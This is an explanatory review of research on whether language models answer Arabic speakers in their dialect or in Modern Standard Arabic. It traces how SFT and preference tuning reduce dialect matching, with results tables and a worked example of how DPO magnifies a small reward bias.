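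English requests reversed the advantage. The base models failed completely, while the finished Command models produced a little dialect. Post-training may have made these models less likely to use dialect unasked, but it also gave them their limited ability to use it on request. It did not erase what they had learned about dialect, since Command-R+ wrote more of it when the prompt included five examples.

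Even if the gap in the Command models is real, it reflects all of post-training, because Robinson and colleagues had no checkpoint from between SFT and preference tuning. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2024 defaulted to MSA and suggestive evidence that one company's post-training increased this, but they provide no evidence about the effect of preference tuning itself.

### Newer Arabic models

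All nine of those models are now old, so their scores say little about what users get today. Elozeiri and colleagues reran the dialect requests on two newer models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. They used the requests once as they were and once with an explicit instruction to reply in the dialect. These are the ADI2 scores:

| Dialect | ALLaM, no instruction | ALLaM, told to use dialect | Fanar, no instruction | Fanar, told to use dialect |
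|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.158 |

Fanar hardly ever matched the user's dialect, although its developers made it for Arabic speakers. When told to write Egyptian, it scored about twenty times higher. A large part of the failure therefore comes from the model's default rather than a lack of ability, at least in Egyptian and Moroccan. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for evidence that several other models process dialect internally as if it were MSA and found none, so this does not seem to be the cause.

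The low Syrian scores are partly due to the measure. With the instruction, ALLaM scores 0.260 for Syrian but 0.613 on the regional macro-score, so it was evidently writing Levantine Arabic. Fanar's macro-score for Saudi is only 0.076, so an instruction was not enough for that dialect.

Jon and colleagues found a similar gap between default and ability in translation. They had models translate English sentences into MSA and 15 dialects, asking once simply for "Arabic" and once for the dialect by name. They scored the results with chrF, which measures the overlap in letter sequences with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored as follows:

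| Human translation used for comparison | Asked for "Arabic" | Asked for the variety by name |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Egyptian | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Omani | 50.7 | 46.9 |

When asked for "Arabic", the model wrote something close to MSA. Naming the dialect helped for every dialect except Omani, probably because the Omani reference translations are themselves close to MSA. Defaulting to MSA is easier to defend in translation than in a chat, since an English speaker who asks for Arabic hasn't indicated that they want a dialect.

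Not every model followed the instruction. Jon and colleagues had 100 translations into Egyptian rated by hand for accuracy and dialect, each out of 100. Jais-2-70B, a large Arabic model, scored 98.5 for dialect, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.0. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, scored 93.0 for accuracy but only 36.4 for dialect, so it conveyed the meaning correctly in the wrong variety. The test sentences come from MADAR, a public collection from 2018 that also supplied AL-QASIDA's travel phrases. The models may have seen MADAR in training, so the high scores may be somewhat inflated.

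Developers can deliberately include dialect in post-training. *Jais 2* (2026) reports SFT data with 458,000 instructions for Moroccan Arabic, 1.85 million for Egyptian, and about 613,000 translation pairs covering a wider range of dialects. The Jais Team then applied DPO. The dialect data may be one reason Jais-2-70B did so well, but the model is also large and was pretrained on a great deal of Arabic text. Its scores were measured after all of this training, so they don't show what SFT contributed or whether DPO undid any of it.

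### Dialogues from 13 countries

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models and two large commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its dataset, ArabCulture-Dialogue, has 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both MSA and the local dialect. A language model drafted the MSA conversations, then 26 native speakers corrected them and rewrote them in dialect.

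In the comprehension task, models had to pick the culturally appropriate next line from three options. GPT-5 was right 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, so dialect was no longer a handicap for this model. Smaller models still did worse in dialect. SILMA, for example, scored 78.3% in MSA and 71.6% in dialect. *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on 3,135 exam-style questions that translators had put into MSA and five dialects. These models were also less accurate in the dialects. Even if models understand dialect better than they produce it, small models don't necessarily understand it as well as MSA.

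The commercial models could also write dialect when told to. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to translate the MSA conversations into the local dialect and measured the dialectness of the results. The native speakers' versions and GPT-5's translations both averaged 0.61, and Gemini's averaged 0.67. Fanar reached 0.44, and Hala-9B, another Arabic model, only 0.06, which is practically MSA. GPT-5 also graded the translations for quality and gave its own the highest average, 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the native speakers' versions. The dialectness scores are more trustworthy because they come from separate software.

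In another task, models had to continue a conversation in either MSA or a named dialect, and a program called GlotLID classified the variety of each reply. It recognized the requested dialect in 45.4% of GPT-5's dialect replies and 50.5% of Gemini's. These figures probably understate how often the models succeeded, because GlotLID assigns only one label and many sentences are valid in several dialects. It isn't fully reliable for MSA either, recognizing only 71.8% of GPT-5's MSA replies.

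The researchers also used SFT to train three multilingual models for this task. The table shows the results before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Quality" is GPT-5's grade, and "variety" is the share of replies that GlotLID classified as the requested variety.

| Model | MSA quality | MSA variety | Dialect quality | Dialect variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 → 0.750 | 0.785 → 0.700 | 0.516 → 0.514 | 0.064 → 0.127 |
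| Qwen3 8B | 0.549 → 0.800 | 0.827 → 0.744 | 0.430 → 0.536 | 0.041 → 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.793 → 0.825 | 0.780 → 0.769 | 0.604 → 0.604 | 0.164 → 0.170 |

After SFT, all three models gave better answers in MSA but kept to MSA less reliably. In dialect, they used the right variety more often, though still rarely, and Gemma barely improved. The quality of dialect answers rose in Qwen3 and hardly changed in the other two. Al Kautsar and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between quality and control over the variety, but their figures show that trade-off only for MSA.

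SFT moved these models slightly away from the standard, so it does not always push models toward it. But the researchers were training finished assistants for a narrow task. A developer's SFT on a base model, with millions of examples of every kind, could have a different effect.

### Current commercial models

Every writing task in ArabCulture-Dialogue specifies which variety to use. The results show that GPT-5 can write dialect on request, but not how it responds when a user starts chatting in Egyptian Arabic without specifying a variety.

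Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *Beyond Fluency*, which tests more recent models. They put 31 questions in Saudi dialect to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, without saying which variety the answers should be in. But they set out to measure knowledge of Saudi idioms and customs. One question concerns a phrase that means "dash to the shop and come back". Its verb looks like the word for "blue", so a literal reading gives "blue the grocery". Native speakers listed the points a correct answer should contain, and models lost marks for introducing errors.

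The averages ranged from 42.7% for Claude Opus 5 to 53.1% for Kimi K3. Even strong models can misunderstand dialect phrases, which GPT-5's near-perfect score on multiple-choice questions might have hidden. The averages don't measure how well these models handle everyday Saudi Arabic, because the researchers revised or discarded any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial run.

The most common error type, at 37.3%, was "ambiguous framing". This includes answers in the wrong register, but also any explanation that is misleading without being false. Drifting into MSA falls under a separate error type, "language mixing", which also includes drifting into English. The overall scores combine these with seven other error types, so they can't measure variety matching. A direct test would be easy to run, since AL-QASIDA's dialect requests work with any chat model.

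### Which dialect counts as Egyptian?

The comparisons so far have been between MSA and one dialect per country. But countries have more than one dialect, and some carry more prestige than others. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also favor the prestigious ones by comparing the Egyptian Arabic of educated people in Cairo with Sa'idi, the dialect of southern Egypt. Sa'idi is the second most widely spoken dialect in the country, but many Egyptians associate it with rural life and a lack of education.

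A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which shows how expected that wording is given the text the model learned from. Eida and colleagues took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and made two new versions of each: a Cairene one, usually by changing a single feature, and a nonsense one as a control. For example, where the Cairene version marks the future with *h*, the nonsense version has *d*, which no Arabic dialect uses as a future marker. They then compared the length-adjusted probabilities that five open models assigned to the sentences in 134 such sets.

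Four of the models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so about half the time. When Cairene ranked first, Sa'idi ranked above the nonsense version in around 90% of cases. The models thus treated Sa'idi as recognizable Arabic, but as less likely than Cairene. They favored the Cairene form even though it was out of place in most of the sentences, which were still Sa'idi apart from the one altered feature.

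Eida and colleagues also compared MSA with the Arabic of Cairo, Alexandria and Aswan. Four of the five models assigned MSA the highest probability. The exception was NileChat-4B, which had been trained further on Egyptian text. It still preferred Cairene to Sa'idi about as strongly as the other models did.

Jasmine-350M, one of the four models that favored MSA, had never gone through instruction tuning, so at least some of the preference for MSA can exist before post-training. This is compatible with the base models' good scores in AL-QASIDA, because MSA may be the most probable kind of Arabic without context, but the most probable continuation of a request in Egyptian can still be Egyptian.

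These probabilities don't show how a model would answer a Sa'idi speaker, and neither would ADI2, because it only checks the country. A model that answered every Sa'idi speaker in Cairene could score as well as one that answered in Sa'idi.

To test whether Sa'idi speakers would get less accurate answers, the researchers inserted Cairene or Sa'idi features into multiple-choice exam questions and gave the questions to three of the models. With one feature changed, accuracy was usually lower in Sa'idi, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. With two or more changed, it was 0.8 to 3.9 points lower.

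The gap looks far larger when measured by how many correct answers become wrong. Of the questions NileChat-4B answered correctly in Cairene, it got 30% to 35% wrong when a single feature was Sa'idi. But of the questions it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it also got 28% to 32% wrong in Cairene. Most of these losses therefore reflect sensitivity to wording, and only a small part reflects a disadvantage for Sa'idi. Eida and colleagues tested whether losses in one direction significantly outnumbered those in the other. The difference was significant most consistently for Jais-2-8B, and only under some conditions for NileChat-4B and Llama 3.1.

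## Which training stage removes the matching

AL-QASIDA compared base models only with finished assistants, so it could not show whether SFT or preference tuning reduced matching in the Command models. If SFT is the cause, developers need example answers in dialect. If preference tuning is the cause, they need different preference judgments, and adding dialect examples during SFT may do little good because preference tuning would undo their effect.

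Identifying the stage that removes the matching requires checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each training stage. Most companies publish at most the base model and the finished assistant. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, also publishes the checkpoints in between for its OLMo and Tülu models. Nine of the ten models that Kou and colleagues followed come from Ai2, and the tenth, Zephyr, comes from the company Hugging Face.

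### The trace in English

Kou and colleagues started from 287 requests in Standard American English, such as how-to questions, small talk and questions asking for advice. They used rules and word lists to rewrite each one in British English, Australian English, African American English, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. They also wrote an informal and a formal version in Standard English. In one request, the user buys theater tickets for a sister "who keeps dragging me to the movies". The African American English version has "keep" instead of "keeps" and "y'all" instead of "you", but the content is the same.

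Every checkpoint answered every version six times. Kou and colleagues calculated the convergence ratio for each variety. The ratio is 0 if the user's variety makes no difference to the reply and 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do.

British spelling gives the clearest picture. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a ratio of 0.171. This fell to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO, and then stayed at 0.060 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT therefore removed 0.051 and DPO 0.062, while reinforcement learning had practically no effect. The split between SFT and DPO varies a good deal among the seven models whose base version was part of the study:

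| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |

Matching drops more at SFT than at DPO in five of the seven cases. On these figures, preference tuning is one of two causes of the loss, and usually the smaller one.

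### The problem with the base model's score

The drop at SFT is less certain than the table suggests, because there is no standard way to give a base model a chat request. Kou and colleagues tried three: the bare request for the model to continue; the request in the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's in the finished model; and the request in a transcript introduced as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant.

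For informal register, the base model's prompt format determines which training stage appears to remove the matching. The OLMo-2-7B base model had a ratio of 0.413 with the chat template and 0.023 with the transcript. The paper's main table reports the transcript figure. The later checkpoints, which always use the chat template, scored 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. Compared with 0.413, these scores suggest that SFT removed nearly all of the matching, but compared with 0.023, they suggest that SFT slightly increased it and DPO then removed most of it.

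A likely reason for the gap is that the words "helpful assistant" in a transcript lead the base model to write politely, because it was trained on plenty of text in which assistants and customer service staff write that way. The chat template lacks this cue, so with it the model may continue in the user's style.

Six of the models answered in all three formats. From base to SFT, matching of British spelling fell under every format in only three of the six, and matching of informal register also fell under every format in only three of the six. Format differences do not affect the comparison between SFT and DPO, because both checkpoints use the same template. From SFT to DPO, matching of informal register fell in all ten models, while matching of British spelling fell in nine and stayed level in OLMo-3.1-32B.

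The evidence shows that the DPO stage, with the data these developers used, makes English replies less responsive to informality and British spelling. The evidence that SFT reduces matching is weaker, although SFT may have had the larger effect.

Post-training weakened OLMo-2-7B's response to casual writing but left much of its response to formal writing in place. After DPO, the model still had a ratio of 0.141 for formal requests, more than twice its ratio for British spelling.

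The replies also did not become stiffer for dialect users in particular. Kou and colleagues used a model trained to rank formality to compare replies to dialect users with replies to equally informal users of Standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect users were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none.

### African American English

The base models barely matched African American English. OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.022 when it continued the bare request and 0.001 with the transcript. After SFT the ratio was close to zero, so preference tuning had almost nothing to remove.

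Kou and colleagues ran the same comparison on five of the models using 225 tweets that people wrote in African American English, each with a human translation into Standard English. With the chat template, the OLMo-2-7B base model had a ratio of 0.150 on these tweets, compared with 0.017 on the rule-made requests. The ratio was 0.008 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. This looks like a real loss that happened entirely at SFT. But with the transcript, the base model scored only 0.003 on the same tweets, so the size of the loss again depends on the format. The difference between the two sets of requests also suggests that rule-made dialect can understate how far a base model matches its users' dialect.

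When told to use the dialect after DPO, OLMo-2-7B still produced it at 0.567 of the authentic rate, Tülu-3-8B at 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B at 0.411. For Singlish, the figures were lower, between 0.25 and 0.39. As with Fanar in Egyptian, much of the failure is therefore in what the models write without such an instruction. Kou and colleagues do not report the same test for the base models, however, so training may also have reduced the models' ability to produce dialect.

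They also tested 12 model families without intermediate checkpoints. The final release matched informal register less than the base model did in all 12 families, and matched British spelling less in nine. Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly matched African American English, with ratios of at most 0.009.

Surprisingly, the commercial chatbots had ratios for Nigerian Pidgin from 0.116 (GPT-5.3) to 0.502 (Kimi-K2.5), while no finished open model in the main trace exceeded 0.046. A finished assistant can therefore match a low-prestige variety without being told to. Nigerian Pidgin is so far from Standard English that many linguists treat it as a separate language, and the chatbots may reply in Pidgin for the same reason that they reply to French in French. Without the chatbots' checkpoints, nobody outside the companies can tell which training stage produced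 the matching.

### What an update favors

A model that answers everyone in Standard English may have learned to ignore the user's variety, or it may have learned to avoid some varieties more than others. Because either could produce the same replies, Kou and colleagues measured how each training stage changed the model's probabilities.

They took the SFT model's reply to the Standard English version of a request and made a copy of it in the user's variety, with the same content. For each reply, they calculated how much a stage had raised or lowered its probability, averaged over its tokens (words or word fragments):

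Δ(request, reply) = [log P_after(reply | request) − log P_before(reply | request)] / number of tokens

The matching bonus combines four of these values:

matching bonus = [Δ(dialect request, dialect reply) − Δ(dialect request, standard reply)] − [Δ(standard request, dialect reply) − Δ(standard request, standard reply)]

The first bracket measures how much the stage favored the dialect reply over the standard one for a dialect user, and the second measures the same for a Standard English user. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general shift toward or away from dialect, leaving only the change that depends on the user. A positive bonus means the stage pushed the model toward matching.

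Suppose that, for a dialect user, a stage raises the log-probability per token of the dialect reply by 0.010 and of the standard reply by 0.040. The first bracket is then −0.030. If the corresponding increases for a Standard English user are 0.015 and 0.027, the second bracket is −0.012, and the bonus is −0.030 − (−0.012) = −0.018. Over a reply of 100 tokens, this small per-token bonus adds up to −1.8, which corresponds to a factor of about six in the relative probability of the two replies.

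These are the bonuses for OLMo-2-7B:

| Stage | British spelling | Informal register | African American English | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.011 | −0.037 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| DPO | +0.002 | −0.004 | −0.018 | −0.007 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 | +0.001 |

In the DPO row, only the figure for African American English clearly differs from zero. The DPO bonus for this dialect was negative in nine of the ten models.

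Kou and colleagues then compared British and Australian spelling with African American English and Singlish. They adjusted for each reply's length and its likelihood before DPO, because a stage that makes improbable replies more probable in general will seem to favor dialect, where replies are already improbable. With this adjustment, the DPO update favored matching the two spelling systems over matching the two dialects in all ten models, by 0.020 per token on average. Without the adjustment, one model, OLMo-2-32B, showed the opposite.

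DPO favored British spelling only relative to African American English. In most of the models the bonus for British spelling was close to zero, so DPO mainly discouraged matching African American English. The result also calls for some caution. In the analysis they had registered in advance, Kou and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in nine models, but it was clearly above zero in only two. They added the more sensitive comparison afterwards.

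DPO halved the use of British spelling in OLMo-2-7B's replies to British users, yet the bonus stayed near zero. Both can happen because the first measure counts words, while the bonus compares odds. For example, a model might use British spelling 20% of the time for British users and 1% of the time for Americans, a gap of 19 points. If training cuts the odds of British spelling to a third for everybody, the rates become about 7.7% and 0.3%, and the gap shrinks to about 7 points. The convergence ratio falls steeply, but the bonus is zero because training cut the odds by the same factor for both groups. Training can therefore flatten the replies by favoring the standard in general, without teaching the model anything about who the user is.

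### Prestige or type of feature

Kou and colleagues ranked the varieties by prestige in advance, using earlier studies of people's attitudes. British English was at the top, Australian English in the middle, and the other four, classed as stigmatized, at the bottom. The models' matching already followed this ranking before post-training. For OLMo-2-7B, the rank correlation was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO. Post-training lowered the level of matching but did not create the order.

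One of the paper's main predictions was that the gap in matching between prestigious and stigmatized English would grow mostly at the preference stage. Instead, the gap in the replies shrank from 0.230 in the OLMo-2-7B base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. Matching of the stigmatized varieties was already near zero, so only matching of prestigious English could fall much.

It is also unclear whether prestige explains the DPO result at all. In this test, the two prestigious varieties differ from American English mainly in spelling, while African American English differs in grammar and Singlish mostly in its particles and vocabulary. It may be easier for a model to keep *colour* for a British user than to adjust its verbs, regardless of prestige. Kou and colleagues point out that Singlish particles and British spelling are both matters of vocabulary, yet the bonuses for them had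 opposite signs in seven of the ten models. This counts against a simple split between vocabulary and grammar. But adding a particle differs from respelling a word, and Kou and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two explanations.

Swiss German could help separate the effect of prestige from that of linguistic distance from the standard language. It has high prestige among its speakers but differs from Standard German in grammar and vocabulary as well as spelling. If DPO discouraged matching Swiss German as strongly as it discouraged matching African American English, prestige would be a poor explanation.

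### The responsible stage depends on the data

Research on a related problem suggests that another developer's models would not lose their matching at the same stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. They had 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, write 16 answers per prompt in 15 kinds of task, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

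Two of the versions went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. For the Think version, the SFT answers came from only two other models and included long chains of reasoning. For the Instruct version, they came from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
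|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct ended up with nearly the same diversity. DPO barely reduced Think's diversity, which was already low, but removed a substantial share of Instruct's, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong general conclusion about DPO. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its diversity but were much less accurate.

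The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct version started SFT from the Think version after its SFT, rather than from the base model. Instruct then regained some of the diversity that Think had lost. The OLMo-3-7B that Kou and colleagues trace is the same Instruct model, so its "SFT" step in the table of British spelling covers two rounds of SFT.

Diversity is different from matching, because a model could give an Egyptian user 16 very different answers, all in MSA, or 16 nearly identical ones in Egyptian. The two also changed differently in OLMo-3-7B, where diversity fell more at SFT than at DPO, while British spelling fell by 0.008 at SFT and by 0.022 at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues therefore do not show which stage removes matching, but they do show that a stage's effect depends on what earlier stages have left for it to change.

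Fiction offers a closer test of matching, because the opening of a story sets a style that the model can follow or ignore. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four checkpoints of OLMo 32B the openings of stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing website. For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations varied in style 6.03 times as much as the human originals. The ratio was 0.84 after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. By the final checkpoint, the model continued literary and amateur stories in almost the same style.

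As in the English trace, most of the drop comes at SFT, where the prompt format also changed. The base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in the chat template, so the format change may have contributed to the drop. It cannot explain the further drop at DPO, where the format stayed the same. In both traces, preference tuning continued a loss that had probably begun earlier.

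### What carries over to diglossic languages

One base model's informal ratio fell from 0.413 to 0.023 when only the text around the request changed. The Command base models' lead on Arabic in AL-QASIDA could likewise grow or shrink with the format of the request, so a fair comparison would have to try several formats.

The English trace also shows that DPO can reduce matching on its own after SFT is complete, which removes one objection to the suspicion about preference tuning. This can probably happen in Arabic, Swiss German or Tamil too, since nothing in the method is specific to English.

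Results from one model don't establish how much each stage contributes in another. If a developer's SFT examples answer every Arabic request in MSA, the model would probably lose its dialect at SFT, and a test of its preference stage would find little change. If another developer's examples include many answers in dialect, as those for Jais 2 did, the model would reach preference tuning with more dialect to lose. Preference tuning could therefore be responsible for the loss in the second model but not in the first.

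The near-zero starting point for African American English may not apply to Arabic either. Base models had some of the best scores for matching Arabic dialects in AL-QASIDA, even if copying explains part of this. Post-training may therefore have more matching to remove in Arabic.

It is unclear which English result is the best guide to Arabic. Egyptian Arabic has its own grammar, as African American English does, but it is used more like informal English, because the same person speaks it at home and switches to MSA for a speech. Matching of informal English fell at the preference stage in every model, while matching of formal English persisted. If Arabic models show the same pattern, they will still match users who write in MSA but stop matching those who write in dialect. English training data cannot test this, because an informal English reply can still be in the standard variety.

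### No trace of Arabic checkpoints yet

No published study appears to have followed variety matching through the training stages of an Arabic model. Robinson and colleagues compared only base and finished versions, and Elozeiri and colleagues used only finished ones.

The material for such a study now exists. The Jais Team released checkpoints from every stage of *Jais 3* (2026). However, these models started from assistants that had already been through post-training, so they have no untouched base version. Their preference stage is also unusual. The developers of the underlying models had used the same method to stop small models from repeating themselves, a narrower aim than teaching a model which of two answers people prefer.

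A quicker test could use Tülu-3-8B, which is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base version of that Llama model was among the best at matching Arabic dialects in AL-QASIDA, and Ai2 has published Tülu's checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Running AL-QASIDA's dialect requests and their MSA equivalents on these checkpoints would show whether matching in Arabic falls at the same stages as in English. Because most of Tülu 3's post-training data is in English, a drop at DPO would mean that even largely English preference data can push a model toward MSA. It would not show what happens when Arabic speakers compare answers in Arabic.

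## Why training favours the standard variety

Without a trace of an Arabic model through each stage of training, explanations for the MSA default rest on indirect evidence. The four main candidates are the training text, the mathematics of preference tuning, the reward models that supply the scores, and the way a model represents dialect internally. Training text could produce the default before post-training begins, whereas a biased reward model can have an effect only once developers start training on its scores.

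### Most written Arabic is in the standard

Developers soon run out of natural Arabic text. For *Jais 3*, the Jais Team collected Arabic from 83 snapshots of the web, dating from 2013 to 2024, and added collections of classical texts, poetry and news. These sources made up only 19% of the text in the model's continued pretraining. The team describes much of the Arabic on the web as classical, religious or news prose, which normally uses the standard variety. To get a large amount of dialect text, the team used language models to translate English conversations into dialect. It also converted English web text into Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters.

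Automatic cleaning can remove still more dialect. Zaghouani warned of this on linguistic grounds alone, but the Jais Team measured the effect. With default settings, their quality filter discarded 12% of the translated dialect collection. One rule used a list of offensive words that also matched parts of harmless words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Correcting the list restored 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed. The default filter would also have deleted all of the Arabizi and a third of a collection of classical and modern texts with full vowel marks. It therefore penalized unusual-looking text in general, including dialect. The team adjusted the rules for each source and kept over 99% of the dialect collection, but they found the problem only by reading what the filter had discarded.

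The balance of MSA and dialect in the training text seems to matter. In the study by Eida and colleagues, only the model with extra pretraining on Egyptian text did not favor MSA over Egyptian. The models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment. Eida and colleagues also describe a cycle that could make the imbalance last. Speakers of low-prestige dialects may avoid writing them online, which leaves less dialect text for training later models.

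Spelling may add to the effect. Sallouh and colleagues list the fixed spelling of MSA among the possible causes of the default, though they did not test it. Suppose a model gives an MSA word a probability of 40% and its Egyptian equivalent 60%, split evenly among three spellings. Egyptian is more likely overall, but the MSA word is the most likely single option, so a system that always took the most likely option would write MSA. Chat systems often sample at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them. The squares are 0.16 for MSA and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for Egyptian, so the chance of Egyptian drops from 60% to 43%.

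### Post-training data repeats the imbalance

Much Arabic instruction data is translated from English, including most of the examples that teach Jais 3 to use tools. Jon and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini wrote something close to MSA when asked simply for "Arabic", so a developer who uses a model to translate an English dataset without naming a dialect will probably get MSA answers.

Even developers who deliberately include dialect may divide the varieties by subject. In the Jais 3 data, about 70% of the questions and answers on the customs, food and history of Arab countries are in dialect. Questions on law, finance and medicine are in MSA, as are requests to edit spreadsheets and reports. The team also had a model rewrite web passages in a formal, a humorous and a simplified style, and about 88% of the humorous versions came out in dialect. This division fairly reflects how Arabs use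 the two varieties, but a model that learns it may answer in MSA when an Egyptian asks about a rental contract in Egyptian, because the legal questions in its training data were in MSA.

Dialect is even rarer in preference data. Kou and colleagues studied the preference sets of two open English models and found dialect features in 0.81% of requests for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% for Tülu 3. The true shares could be lower, because their software reports too many features in users' requests, or higher, because it looks for only a few features per dialect.

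The Arabic example is more extreme because both answers in every training pair are in MSA. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built a set of preference pairs about proper behavior in the 22 countries of the Arab League. They took English descriptions of local customs, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a preferred and a discouraged behavior for each, and translated the results into MSA. Native speakers then checked the Arabic test pairs for fluency and naturalness. The 15,530 Arabic training pairs can teach a model whether holding hands in public is acceptable in Egypt or Lebanon, but not whether an Egyptian would prefer an answer in Egyptian Arabic.

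DPO on pairs of MSA answers could still change how often a model uses dialect, because the pairs determine which MSA answer should become more likely but do not constrain the probability of dialect answers. Liang and colleagues scored their models on cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy, and these scores do not show whether dialect use changed.

Defaulting to the standard variety is also partly a choice. According to *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024), a study of question answering in English and Arabic, the "common wisdom" among researchers was that Arabic systems should understand dialect but write mainly in MSA. The paper describes this as reasonable for factual questions, since most trusted Arabic sources are in MSA. Evaluation reinforces the choice. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues observe that researchers test mostly in MSA because it has far more annotated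 data. If a developer chooses among candidate models by their scores on MSA tests, a model's loss of dialect will not affect the decision.

Data can therefore explain why models default to MSA, and SFT data can explain why post-training strengthens that default. It is harder to explain how preference sets with almost no dialect could reduce matching, as they did in English. One possible explanation lies in the mathematics of preference tuning.

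### How preference tuning magnifies a small bias

Preference tuning weighs the reward of a model's replies against the penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the SFT version. In its standard form, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets the price of that difference. The exact solution is

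P_new(reply | request) = P_ref(reply | request) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to that request add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose that a request from an Egyptian user has only two possible replies, one in Egyptian and one in MSA, with the same content. The reference model gives the Egyptian reply a probability of 0.30. Its reward is 0.2 lower than that of the MSA reply, and β is 0.1. Only the difference in reward matters, so the MSA reply can count as 0 and the Egyptian one as −0.2:

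- Egyptian: 0.30 × exp(−0.2 / 0.1) = 0.30 × 0.135 = 0.041
- MSA: 0.70 × exp(0) = 0.70
- New probability of the Egyptian reply: 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.70) = 0.055

The share of Egyptian replies falls from 30% to about 5.5%, even though a reward gap of 0.2 is small. In the usual formula for reward models, that gap corresponds to judges picking the MSA reply over the Egyptian one 55% of the time, a preference few people would notice in their own choices.

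The result depends heavily on β. With the same reward gap, the share would be 22% at β = 0.5 and 0.8% at β = 0.05. Real training also stops before it reaches the exact solution, and real replies differ in more than variety, so 5.5% is not a forecast for any model. The example shows only that training can turn a slight preference among judges into a strong one in the model.

Lowering the reward for dialect is only one way to go wrong. Any reward that ignores the user's variety multiplies the odds of a dialect reply by the same factor for everyone. The table adds a user who writes in MSA and gets a dialect reply 2% of the time before training. It shows the share of dialect replies after training with three different rewards, at β = 0.1:

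| User writes in | Before | 0.2 extra for MSA replies | 0.2 extra for dialect replies | 0.2 extra for replies in the user's variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 30% | 5.5% | 76% | 76% |
| MSA | 2% | 0.3% | 13% | 0.3% |

Rewarding dialect for everybody helps the Egyptian user but also gives dialect to 13% of the people who wrote in MSA. Only a reward that depends on the request as well as the reply moves replies to the two users in opposite directions. A reward that ignores the request can enlarge or shrink a difference the reference model already makes between the users, but it cannot teach a model that treats them alike after SFT to match each user's variety.

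Preference tuning also has trouble undoing an existing default. If SFT has left the Egyptian user with only 2% dialect replies, tuning with unbiased judges will keep the figure at 2%. Raising it to 50% at β = 0.1 would require a reward advantage of about 0.39 for dialect, which corresponds to judges choosing the dialect reply 60% of the time. Judges may well favour dialect that often, but they would seldom get to choose between the two varieties, because if the model writes both replies in each comparison, only about 4% of comparisons will pair a dialect reply with an MSA one.

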